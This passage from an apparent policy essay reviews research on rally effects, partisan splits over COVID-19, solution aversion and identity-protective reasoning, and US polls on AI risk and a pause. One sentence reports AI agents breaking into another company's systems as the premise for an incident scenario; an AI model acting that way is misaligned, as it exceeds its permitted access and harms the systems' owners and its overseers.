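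UNC-Chapel Hill (2020), describing research by its own psychologists, reported an average swing of 14 points for world leaders and gains of 15 to 20 for American governors. Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning states both rallied around governors of the other party as much as around their own party's. So Americans could still rally across party lines in 2020, but more around their governors than around the president. The governors' rallies were weaker in states with a history of natural disasters, which suggests that people get used to emergencies.

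The psychologists also concluded that approval rose along with case numbers, but this conclusion is much less secure. Pepinsky (2020), in *COVID-19 Cases Counts, Political Support, and Cointegration*, objected that any two series that trend upward will look related. He reanalyzed the Hong Kong data with a standard correction for such trends, and the relationship disappeared. He checked only that dataset, using the simplest model he knew. His objection applies to the link with case counts, not to the rise in approval itself.

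Fear alone does not seem to produce a rally. *Rallying around the leader in times of crises* used German surveys that followed the same people through the pandemic and found that perceived threat raised approval of the leader while anxiety lowered it. Some of what looks like a rally may also be ordinary approval of a policy. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* summarizes European research that attributed the rise in support for governments to people judging the lockdowns good and necessary.

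### Support for a leader and agreement about a risk

Approval ratings measure what people think of a leader, not whether they agree about how dangerous something is, and one can change without the other.

The 2026 war with Iran is a clear case. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, reviewed American polls from the war's first two months. At the start, 61% agreed that Iran posed a real threat to national security, and in another poll 84% called it at least a minor threat. Yet support for the military action never reached a majority. Trump's average approval slipped from 41% just before the attack to 39% in early April, although tariffs and immigration enforcement may have contributed. Most people accepted that there was a danger and doubted the president's answer to it. (They also doubted its urgency, since 59% said Iran had posed no imminent military threat.)

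A president's approval may rise by 20 points after a crisis while Democrats and Republicans disagree as much as before about what caused it and what to do next. This would be a poor sort of unity for AI policy, because it would help the president do whatever they already wanted to do.

In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, Myrick (2021) used decades of Gallup data to show that security crises narrowed the partisan gap in presidential approval only briefly. The distance between party leaders and the nearness of an election explained far more of the gap than the crises did. In a separate experiment, 2,500 American adults read intelligence reports about threats from China. Democrats' and Republicans' attitudes toward China converged when nonpartisan experts delivered the information, but moved further apart when the same information came with a cue from party leaders. Neither version reduced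 people's dislike of the other party. The experiment suggests that agreement about a risk depends heavily on who describes it, though results about a foreign rival may not carry over to AI.

### When the harm comes from a company

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any foreign government behind them. An incident like that fails Mueller's first condition and may fail his second, since the president need not be involved. The public is unlikely to rally around the company that built the system. It might rally around the president if he takes charge quickly, but a Republican president would need support from Democrats, most of whom already distrusted the government on AI.

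Governors and Congress are more plausible, given how they did in 2020. Approval of Congress rose from 22% in early March 2020 to 30% in April, with gains among Democrats, Republicans and independents, while Trump's approval was falling. Gallup thought the reason might be the $2 trillion relief package that both parties had just passed. The eight-point rise was small, but it may have been a response to the parties acting together, which would make it more relevant to AI legislation than a rise in one politician's popularity.

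The opposition would also have less reason to stay silent. Connally had to retreat because criticizing the president in 1979 looked like weakening the country in front of Iran. Asking why the government let a company release an unsafe system would not help a foreign enemy, so opposition leaders could ask it on the first day. They could also bring up the company's allies in the other party. On Brody's account, such criticism would end a rally almost immediately. It need not divide people over the risk, however, if politicians in both parties directed it at the company. Blaming the same company might unite the public somewhat as patriotism does, though research on rallies offers little evidence either way.

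If a foreign government used AI to attack the United States, most of Mueller's conditions would hold again. The president might then get a rally like those in earlier crises, although the Iran war shows that even a foreign adversary no longer guarantees one. After many AI incidents, investigators may need weeks to establish what a system did and whether anyone intended it, and a rally could fade in that time. In 2020, the general rise in approval lasted about four weeks.

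## How party leaders split the public over COVID-19

Americans were already dividing by party over COVID-19 while approval of their governments was still rising. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) reports a survey of 3,000 adults conducted on March 20–23, 2020, a week after President Trump declared a national emergency. Democrats were more worried than Republicans and more likely to be keeping away from other people. Two weeks later, a Canadian survey found almost no difference between supporters of that country's main parties. The usual explanation is that American party leaders disagreed about the virus and Canadian leaders did not. This is probably broadly right, but it is hard to establish how much of the American division the leaders caused.

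### Zaller's model of how opinion follows leaders

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how leaders' statements shape public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his receive-accept-sample model, people first receive a message by noticing and understanding it. Those who follow politics receive more messages. People then accept or reject the message, and they tend to reject those that clash with their political loyalties, but only if they know enough to see the clash. A Republican who hears that masks work, without learning who said so, has no partisan reason to doubt it. Accepted messages become "considerations," or reasons for leaning one way or the other, and most people hold a mixture. When a pollster asks a question, people sample the considerations that come to mind, often the most recent ones, and answer from those.

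For a single message, the first two steps give:

P(opinion changes) = P(receives the message) × P(accepts it, once received)

If a person has accepted F considerations for a position and A against it, and answers from one picked at random, the third step gives:

P(supports the position) = F / (F + A)

Suppose that Democratic leaders put out ten messages urging caution about a virus, while Republican leaders put out ten calling the danger exaggerated. Attentive people receive 90% of the messages and accept 80% of those from their own party and 20% of those from the other. An attentive Democrat therefore accepts 7.2 messages for caution (10 × 0.9 × 0.8) and 1.8 against, so the chance of a cautious answer is 80%. For an attentive Republican, it is 20%. Inattentive people receive 30% of the messages and often miss who is speaking, so they accept half of what they receive from either side.

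| Share favoring caution | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (D − R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders disagree, attentive public | 80% | 20% | +60 |
| Leaders disagree, inattentive public | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| All leaders urge caution | 100% | 100% | 0 |

No real country would reach 100%, because people also hear from friends, employers and radio hosts. But the model explains why political scientists expect a prominent issue to divide the public unless leaders agree on it. The model also implies that if leaders disagree, the attention a warning shot attracts will divide people further, rather than unite them as some hope.

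*Novel Coronavirus, Old Partisanship* (Pickup, Stecula and van der Linden, 2020) cites polling in which 89% of Americans followed news about the virus closely in March 2020.

### From leaders' messages to supporters' behavior

Party leaders diverged while the virus still seemed remote to most Americans. Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020) found that Democrats in Congress tweeted about it more often than Republicans and urged people more strongly to take it seriously. Democrats emphasized public health and testing, while Republicans focused on China and the economy. *Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis* notes that this split came well before the national emergency. When an issue does not yet affect people's lives, they have less reason to think it through and may rely more on their leaders. Once they have a view, they may interpret later news to fit it.

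Trump's messages were inconsistent. He compared the virus to seasonal flu and said as late as March 10 that it would go away, but he also stressed the threat, often in the same week.

By the third week of March, party predicted what people said they were doing better than income or education did. Gadarian and colleagues adjusted for factors including age, sex, race, state and how rural a person's county was. The differences below are in percentage points.

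| Said they had | Democrats minus Republicans | Income of $150,000 minus $50,000 | College minus high school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for information on COVID-19 | +19 | 0 | −3 |
| Avoided contact with others | +17 | +8 | −3 |
| Self-quarantined | +12 | +2 | −4 |
| Avoided gatherings | +12 | +1 | −4 |
| Washed hands more | +9 | +5 | −5 |
| Changed travel plans | +6 | +15 | −8 |

Travel is the exception, perhaps because richer people had more trips to cancel. The table also shows that about 86% of all respondents were washing their hands more and 77% were avoiding gatherings, so most Republicans, like most Democrats, were taking precautions.

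People may not do what they tell pollsters they do, and Democrats may have exaggerated their caution to show which side they were on. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Polarization and public health* by using location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other public places from late January to mid-July. They compared counties at the 90th percentile of Trump's 2016 vote share, where he won 81%, with counties at the 10th, where he won 41%. In the second week of April, after adjusting for local conditions, they found 11.5% more visits in the more Republican counties. The gap was widest in mid-May, at 15.2%.

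Those percentages make the gap look larger than it was. Visits nationwide had fallen by 64% in April, so for every 100 visits in January, a very Republican county had about four more in April than a very Democratic one, a difference of about a fifteenth of the total drop.

Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 adults in early April. Strong Democrats said they had cut contact with others by 72% and strong Republicans by 68%. Their predictions differed more, with strong Democrats expecting about 231,000 new cases in April and strong Republicans about 174,000. The researchers offered a random half of the sample a chance to win up to $100 for accurate predictions, and found no sign that this narrowed the gap. The same offer did narrow the partisan gap on an openly political question, so the disagreement about the virus was probably sincere.

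*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) tracked phone locations and more than 13,000 survey responses over ten months and found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not close, even among people at high risk of dying.

### Why the gap grew for masks and shrank for isolation

As the pandemic continued, partisanship affected some precautions more than others. In *When can individual partisanship be tempered?*, Canes-Wrone, Rothwell and Makridis (2026) analyzed 164,327 responses from 54,216 adults, most of whom Gallup surveyed more than once between March 2020 and September 2021.

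At first, Democrats were about 6 points more likely than Republicans to be mostly isolating. The gap reached 26 points in March 2021, halved within a month as vaccines became widely available, and was back near its starting level by September. Most of the change was among Democrats. The gap in worry about catching the virus rose and fell in much the same way. But the gap in mask-wearing grew from 17 points in April 2020 to at least 42 in August 2021, when masks offered most people less protection than before.

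Canes-Wrone and colleagues explain this by the burden and symbolism of each behavior. People gave up isolation once they were safer because it is burdensome and nobody sees it. Masks are easy to wear and visible to everyone, and wearing one had become an identity marker, in the sense used earlier for AI. After vaccination, Republicans became about 7 points less likely to wear a mask, while Democrats became about 10 points more likely, which is hard to explain by health risk alone. Vaccinated Democrats were also going out more, though, so they had more occasions to need a mask. Working from home divided the parties least, presumably because people could lose their jobs for refusing to go in.

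### Deaths among registered Republicans and Democrats

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter records from 2017. They used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to predict how many people of each age, party and county would have died without a pandemic, then measured how far actual deaths exceeded the prediction.

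| Deaths above the expected number | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats, adjusted for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | +7.7 points |

The gap in excess death rates between Republicans and Democrats opened only after every adult could get a vaccine, and it was widest in counties with low vaccination rates. Vaccination is an obvious explanation, though the researchers did not know who had been vaccinated. Republicans and Democrats may also have differed in health, insurance or income in ways that mattered more once new variants of the virus arrived. Almost all of the gap came from Ohio. Florida showed no significant difference over the whole period, which does not fit well with a simple explanation based on national party leaders. The size of the gap is also uncertain. *Excess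 Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an earlier working paper by the same three researchers, put the gap after vaccines at 10.4 points.

County figures suggest that party mattered sooner. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that the virus first hit Democratic-leaning cities, but that between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties. The two findings may be compatible. Democrats can catch the virus from neighbors who don't distance or wear masks, so a county's lack of precautions could raise deaths in both parties. A vaccine mainly protects the person who takes it, so its effects would appear in a comparison of individuals.

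The vaccine gap is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans simply followed Trump, since his own administration had paid to develop the vaccines. By 2021, many Republicans' distrust of public health advice seems not to have depended on him.

### The same plan from different sponsors in seven countries

Survey experiments can isolate the effect of a policy's sponsor by keeping the policy the same. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports one conducted in August 2020 with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person read either a plan that put public health first, with an 18-month lockdown, or one that put economic recovery first, with a six-month lockdown and fewer restrictions. The researchers randomly attributed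 the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts including the World Health Organization. People rated their support from −3 to +3.

Across the seven countries, liberals and conservatives liked the same plan better when it came from their own side's politicians than from the other side's. Plans from experts and from coalitions won broader support and divided people less. This benefit was largest in Sweden, probably because politicians' names had divided Swedes more. A follow-up with 2,463 of the American respondents found the same pattern for proposals to share vaccines with other countries.

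Americans were not unusually easy to divide, which counts against explanations that rely on the two-party system or American cable news. Flores and colleagues think dislike of the other side causes much of the division. Before showing people the plan, they asked how they felt about each group of sponsors, and people who felt warmer toward the sponsors tended to support the plan more. But those feelings explained only about 4% of the variation in support that the other factors did not explain, and the researchers did not vary the feelings experimentally.

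Experts also face easier conditions in an experiment like this than in politics. Respondents read one proposal from one sponsor, and no politician argued against it. Outside a survey, people often hear health officials' recommendations at the same time as their party leaders' opinions of those officials. Conservatives' trust in experts has begun to erode in many countries, so experts may not keep the advantage they had in the experiment.

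### Canada's agreement and Brazil's division

If people in many countries follow their own side's politicians, then what those politicians say should largely determine whether a country divides. Canada is the best-known test. Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) collected 33,142 tweets from 292 members of Parliament for *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* and read all 1,260 that mentioned COVID-19 up to March 28. Members of all three main national parties promoted distancing and handwashing in roughly equal proportions. No member of any party suggested that people were exaggerating the danger.

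The public also showed little partisan division. Across 87 municipalities, the Conservative vote did not predict how often people searched online for "coronavirus," while income, education and population density did. In a survey of 2,499 citizens in early April, supporters of the Liberals, the Conservatives and the New Democratic Party did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or how much they were social distancing, after adjustment for ideology and demographics.

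Canadians' views of the pandemic still differed by ideology. On a scale of perceived seriousness from 0 to 1, the most consistently left-wing Canadians scored 0.87 and the most right-wing 0.71. Parties could have built a partisan divide on this difference, but none had. This is roughly what Zaller's model predicts when leaders agree, although comparing two countries can't prove it because they differ in too many other ways. The survey also took place only weeks into the crisis, before the harms of lockdown had built up.

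In Brazil, by contrast, President Jair Bolsonaro played down the virus. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found that peaks of excess deaths were higher in municipalities where more people had voted for him. The study compared municipalities, so it does not show that his voters were the ones who died. Evidence from outside rich countries is generally scarce. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a systematic review, found only nine studies that met its criteria, all from the United States or Europe.

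### How much of the American gap came from leaders

Some gap would have appeared even if every politician had stayed silent, because the virus reached dense, Democratic cities first, Democratic states issued stay-at-home orders earlier, and managers can work from home more easily than builders. When Allcott and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state and week, which removes the effect of state policy, the gap shrank slightly. It shrank more when they also adjusted for local cases and deaths, population density, age, income, education, occupation and weather. The 11.5% difference in April remained after these adjustments, and the same method found no such gap in 2019.

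Adjustments of this kind can't remove the effect of attitudes that people already held. Republicans may have distrusted scientists and officials before the first American case, and would then have doubted the warnings whatever Trump said. But they had not always played down disease. Gadarian and colleagues note that when Barack Obama was president, Republicans were more worried than Democrats about Ebola, though less likely to take the vaccine against the H1N1 flu. Distrust of a government run by the other party could explain both. Part of the gap in 2020 may also have come from Democrats, who had reason to worry more under a president they distrusted.

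Politicians also listen to their voters. In a state with few cases and many people who could not work from home, a Republican governor might have opposed a lockdown because voters did. The correlation between leaders' positions and public opinion would look the same if the public were influencing the leaders in this way.

The most direct experiment on leaders' influence found almost no effect. In March 2020, Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky showed 3,000 Americans a warning from the Centers for Disease Control (*Partisan endorsement experiments do not affect mass opinion on COVID-19*, 2021). They randomly varied whether the text said that Democrats in Congress, Republicans in Congress or both supported the warning, and whether it added Trump's remark that many people would have "very mild" cases. Neither change consistently affected trust in eight institutions and officials or support for twenty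 policies. The effects were no clearer among people who followed the news closely.

This is a problem for the leader-driven account, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. By late March most people had been hearing about the virus for weeks, so one more clause in a survey would add little. Trump's remark did seem to lower concern among Republicans, but the researchers treat that unplanned test as exploratory. Flores and colleagues also used a stronger cue by presenting the whole plan as a party's proposal instead of mentioning the party's support for someone else's statement. Together, the two experiments suggest that leaders have the most influence when people connect a particular remedy with a particular party.

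Evidence from outside surveys supports the idea that leaders mattered. Bisbee and Lee, in *Mobility and Elite Cues* (2020), found that people in Republican-leaning counties stayed at home more at times when Trump took the virus seriously. The counties' jobs and prior distrust can't explain this result, because they could hardly have changed from week to week. But Trump may have sounded serious when the news was worst, so people may have been reacting to the news instead. Canes-Wrone and colleagues describe a study by Barrios and Hochberg, which found that movement fell more in conservative counties than elsewhere after people learned of a COVID-19 exposure at a conservative political conference in March 2020. Residents of those counties may have been responding to a cue from people they trusted, or to news that the virus had reached people like them.

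Leaders could also narrow the gap by breaking with their party. Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that in states with Republican governors, Democrats' approval of the state's response was 19 points higher once the governor had restricted gatherings, while Republicans' approval hardly changed. But they found no clear effect of stay-at-home orders, and their approval data end on April 2, 2020.

No study separates how much of the gap came from leaders, circumstances and prior distrust. Doing so may not be possible, because leaders had some of their effect by giving existing distrust a target. News outlets also carried leaders' messages, and several studies found that people distanced less after exposure to outlets that played down the risk. Local conditions seem to explain a substantial part of the raw difference in distancing, and leaders probably account for much of the rest. There is stronger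 evidence that leaders influenced what people thought and did in 2020 than that they caused the later difference in deaths.

People could also check some of what leaders said about COVID-19 against what they saw around them. Druckman and colleagues, as summarized by Canes-Wrone and colleagues, found that dislike of the other party had less effect on behavior in counties with worse outbreaks. After an AI incident inside a company's computers, most people would have no such local evidence and would depend more on what their leaders told them.

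## Why people deny a risk: disliked remedies, group identity and distrust

Leaders are only part of the reason a warning divides people. Two people can read the same evidence about a danger and disagree about it more afterward. They may dislike the remedy that comes with the warning, accepting it may put them at odds with people whose respect they need, or they may have good reason to distrust whoever is giving it. These explanations are hard to tell apart, because a conservative who rejects a scientist's case for a carbon tax may have all three reasons. But the difference matters after an AI incident. If people's real objection is to the remedy, a government could offer another one, though that would do little to persuade people who distrust the government.

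### Disliking the remedy

Solution aversion is doubting that a problem is real because one dislikes the proposed remedy. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of this idea. Three tested whether Republicans' skepticism about environmental problems came partly from a clash between their values and the usual remedies, and the fourth concerned crime. One study was correlational, and the others were experiments with 120 to 188 participants each.

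Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the climate experiment. Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy response. Some saw regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others saw a free-market policy, such as one based on new green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who saw the regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% of those who saw the free-market policy. Democrats' beliefs were the same with either policy.

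Another experiment applied the idea to air pollution that harms the lungs. The crime experiment looked for the same bias on the left by asking how often violent home break-ins happen. People who favored gun control were more likely to play down the break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. This matters for the theory because the climate result alone could simply mean that Republicans are less willing to believe scientists.

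The 33-point difference among Republicans is very large for this kind of research, but very uncertain. Even if half of the largest sample had been Republicans, only about 47 of them would have read each version, which gives a margin of error of about 19 points. The true difference could be anywhere from about 14 to 52 points.

For comparison, Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, combined 76 experiments with 76,033 participants. The average message moved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and they expected a new experiment to find an effect between −0.04 and 0.19. Campbell and Kay's difference, 22% against 55%, is about 0.8 on the same scale. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rode and colleagues measured messages against no message, while Campbell and Kay compared two messages that might push people in opposite directions.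 Still, an effect ten times the average from such a small sample will probably shrink in a larger replication.

Later tests of related ideas have had mixed results. Graham Dixon, a communication researcher, told the Niskanen Center in *Polarized Opinion on Climate Change and Messages that Move Conservatives* (2017) that a free-market message made conservatives more accepting of climate change. But Zhou (2016) found that Republicans were more opposed to government action after reading reframed messages, including a free-market one. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports a replication of an older experiment based on the theory that people defend the existing social system against environmental warnings. The replication found limited and mixed evidence for the original effect.

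Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested whether people deny a problem when accepting it would mean giving something up. They let some of their 4,000 American participants keep $20 that the others could only give to climate organizations. Those who kept the money had a motive to tell themselves that climate change was not their doing, but the researchers found no evidence that this motive changed beliefs. However, giving up $20 is a much smaller threat than a carbon tax is to someone who believes in free markets. None of these studies directly repeats the 2014 climate experiment, either.

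Solution aversion also has indirect support. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade scheme among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The belief may produce the support, but Van Boven and colleagues point out that opposition to the policy could equally reduce the belief. Rode and colleagues found that messages changed support for climate policies even less than they changed belief in climate change. If people hold their policy views more firmly than their belief in the problem, the belief is easier to give up when the two conflict.

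### Protecting one's place in a group

Campbell told VICE News that solution aversion is about a person's own ideology, not about being part of a group. Robert Inglis, a Republican congressman, is an example of denial based on group identity, which doesn't require knowing the remedy. Van Boven and colleagues quote his admission that he spent six years in Congress calling climate change "hooey" without looking into the science. All he knew was that Al Gore, the Democratic vice president for most of that time, was for it.

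The legal scholar Dan Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, meaning that people judge evidence by whether accepting it would set them against their own group. He argues that this can be sensible for the individual. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but someone whose opinion offends their group can lose friends, customers or votes. Kahan defines the groups by their values more than by party. *Younger Americans are less politically polarized than older Americans about climate policies* summarizes the theory as a contrast between communitarians, who see climate change as a threat to collective welfare, and individualists.

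*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults and found that cultural groups were furthest apart on climate change among people who knew the most science and were best with numbers. If the groups disagreed because they didn't understand the science, the gap should have been smallest among these people.

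Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic then ran an experiment on numeracy, described in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave 1,111 people a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the numbers came from a skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

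Participants did not see the last column. The 223 makes the cream look effective, but comparing the ratios shows that patients did better without it. Most people got this wrong, though people good with numbers did better. Other participants saw the same kind of numbers presented as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For people bad with numbers, the difference was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning skills to defend their group, so better reasoners are also better at fooling themselves.

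This conclusion has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested it in a large random sample of Americans and found no such link (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, 2023). People may still favor answers that suit their politics, but it is doubtful that numerical skill makes this worse. A related study, *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018), looked at how partisans read climate data, and its one recorded replication failed.

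The handgun experiment also cannot separate party loyalty from ordinary caution about surprising evidence, and adding participants would not fix this. Someone who has read for years that handgun bans reduce crime has good reason to check the numbers twice if they seem to show the opposite. People in different parties usually start with different beliefs about the facts, so both explanations predict the same answers.

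Other results suggest that partisans are more open to unwelcome evidence than Kahan's theory implies. Rode and colleagues expected climate messages to move conservatives less than liberals, but found no significant difference by political affiliation. The average effect was only 0.08, however, so any difference was likely to be small. *Crises and Political Polarization* (2022) reports an experiment from June 2020 in which some Americans could consult official figures before estimating the number of COVID-19 deaths. Those who could, especially Republicans, spent longer on the question than those who could not, so they do not seem to have been avoiding the information.

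Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) ran the experiment most similar to Campbell and Kay's. In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, 3,000 people in the United States and England assessed the same climate study. Some had first read that scientists wanted tighter limits on carbon emissions, and others that scientists wanted research into geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to limit warming. People with opposing values disagreed less about the study if they had read about geoengineering. Those who had read about geoengineering were also slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group, so it had not made them complacent.

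The experiment fits two explanations. One is solution aversion, since geoengineering does not threaten free markets. The other is Kahan's, that people who admire industry hear emission limits as a criticism of industry and of themselves. In his view, they see geoengineering as a celebration of human ingenuity, so they can accept the science without siding with their critics.

### How two careful reasoners can move apart

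People can also diverge without any bias at all. Suppose that Ana and Ben each think there is a 20% chance that AI systems now in development could cause a catastrophe. The head of an AI company then warns that they could. Ana thinks an executive would be 80% likely to say this if it were true, but only 20% likely if it were false, because frightening people is bad for business. Ben agrees about the 80%. But he thinks an executive would be 70% likely to say it even if it were false, because it makes the product sound powerful. Bayes' rule gives the belief each of them should now hold:

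odds after = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

Both start with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Ana multiplies this by 0.8/0.2 and gets odds of 1, a probability of 50%. Ben multiplies it by 0.8/0.7 and gets odds of about 0.29, a probability of 22%.

| Belief that the danger is real | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After one warning | 50% | 22% | 28 |
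| After a second, independent warning from a similar executive | 80% | 25% | 55 |
| After one warning and a test that both trust | 98% | 93% | 5 |

More warnings of the same kind drive Ana and Ben further apart. The last row assumes that both consider the test result 50 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. One such result brings them closer together.

A warning can even lower someone's belief in a risk. Suppose Cara starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. She also thinks executives would talk about catastrophe 80% of the time if the danger were imaginary, but only 40% of the time if it were real, because then they would rather keep quiet. After hearing their warning, she puts the chance at 11%.

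Ben's distrust is rational if his numbers come from years of watching executives exaggerate. If he came up with the 70% only after the executive asked for a pause he didn't want, he is showing solution aversion and using the number to justify it. Sometimes, though, the remedy itself is evidence about the source. An executive who warns of catastrophe and then proposes rules that would ruin smaller competitors has given everyone a fair reason to doubt the warning.

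### Observations that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test changes one feature of a warning and keeps everything else the same. Each explanation then predicts something different.

| What the researcher changes | Solution aversion | Identity-protective cognition | Rational distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remedy, proposed by someone other than the source of the warning | People who dislike the remedy believe the warning less | People believe it less only if the remedy belongs to the other side | No change |
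| The party that endorses the warning | No change | People move toward their own party | People move only if they think the endorsement is informed |
| The source's record of being right | No change | Little change | People who distrusted the source move toward those who trusted it |

Campbell and Kay's climate experiment is reasonably good evidence that distrust of the source does not fully explain denial, because everyone saw the same warming estimate. It is weaker evidence against group identity. Most Americans know which party favors a carbon tax, so changing the remedy also changed which party the message seemed to favor. To separate dislike of the remedy from group identity, an experimenter would need a remedy that offends conservative values but comes from Republicans, or one that fits those values but comes from Democrats.

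Researchers can also separate solution aversion from group identity by comparing people whose values and party loyalties don't match. If solution aversion is right, an independent who strongly believes in free markets should resist evidence for a carbon tax. A loyal Republican with no opinion about markets should resist it only if group identity matters. *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* found that free-market beliefs and conservatism were distinct, and that each helped predict rejection of climate science. This suggests that neither explanation reduces to the other, though the finding is only a correlation.

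Distrust is the hardest of the three explanations to rule out. Partisans tend to think their own politicians are better informed, so a Republican who moves toward a Republican politician's view may be protecting her identity or listening to someone she considers reliable. Rode and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may be aiming for accuracy when they interpret climate information. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to measure trust before and after people hear the warning.

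*Controversy matters* describes an experimental design that would suit research on AI risk. Participants read a newspaper article by a scientist about the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Depending on the version, the scientist gave only information, suggested a law to warn the public, or suggested a law to regulate and mandate solutions. The researchers wanted to know how this affected the scientist's credibility. If they also asked how serious participants thought the danger was, they could see whether a disliked remedy reduces belief in the danger directly or only by damaging trust in the person who proposes it.

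### Politico's poll on AI, China and slowing down

A Politico poll from September 2026 is a rougher test, but it is about AI. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults on September 13–15, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Of those adults, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports more of the results, broken down by 2024 vote. Gaps between these groups only approximate partisan gaps, since they leave out people who didn't vote.

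| | Harris voters | Trump voters | Harris minus Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| See at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Want to pause development | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| Want to continue because of the benefits | 28% | 40% | −12 |

If a third of the sample voted for each candidate, the margin of error on each gap is about five points. The two sides therefore differ about both the danger and a pause, but the poll can't show that they differ more about a pause.

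Most Trump voters did not deny the danger, even though Trump has played it down, and they were as likely as Harris voters to call it almost certain. This fits poorly with strong solution aversion, which would lead Trump voters who don't want a pause to deny the danger. It also fits poorly with the identity explanation, since a loyal supporter protecting his standing in the group would presumably follow the president.

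However, the published totals for the risk and pause questions do not prove that anyone accepted the danger and still wanted to continue. Among Trump voters, 40% wanted to continue and 40% did not report at least a moderate risk, and these could be the same people. The 16% who chose neither policy could account for every Trump voter who saw a risk but did not ask for a pause. The same is possible among Harris voters.

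The poll's question about falling behind other countries is more useful. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's description of respondents as "split" on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps lose ground in order to reduce the risk. If half of them found it unacceptable, at least 13% of the sample must have seen a real danger and still opposed slowing down (63 + 50 − 100), which is a trade-off rather than denial. Someone who expects China to continue regardless may think an American pause would give up the lead without making anyone safer. Politico reported that Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize the lead, but Goddard's summary gives no figures for this.

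Other polls also suggest that people weigh the drawbacks of caution, and majorities seem to want caution unless a question mentions a serious enough drawback. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported a Fox News survey in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development that manages the risks to rapid development that keeps the country ahead of rivals like China. Politico's question mentioned that being careful might mean falling behind, but Fox's did not. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press that about eight in ten adults in the October AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said so about competing with China. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not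 stop it.

The Politico results look more like a disagreement about priorities than about facts, though mild solution aversion could still explain the ten-point gap in belief. A few days before the poll, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for American companies to slow down together, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, so many respondents would have connected the danger with that remedy. Distrust could also explain some of the gap. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, but 26% agreed with Ben that the warnings are marketing.

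### Remedies that offend different people

A pause is only one possible response to an AI incident. People who value economic growth or a lead over China dislike the idea, and they are more common among Trump voters. But Musk's support makes a pause harder to treat as a Democratic idea, so for now people probably dislike it more for its drawbacks than for who supports it.

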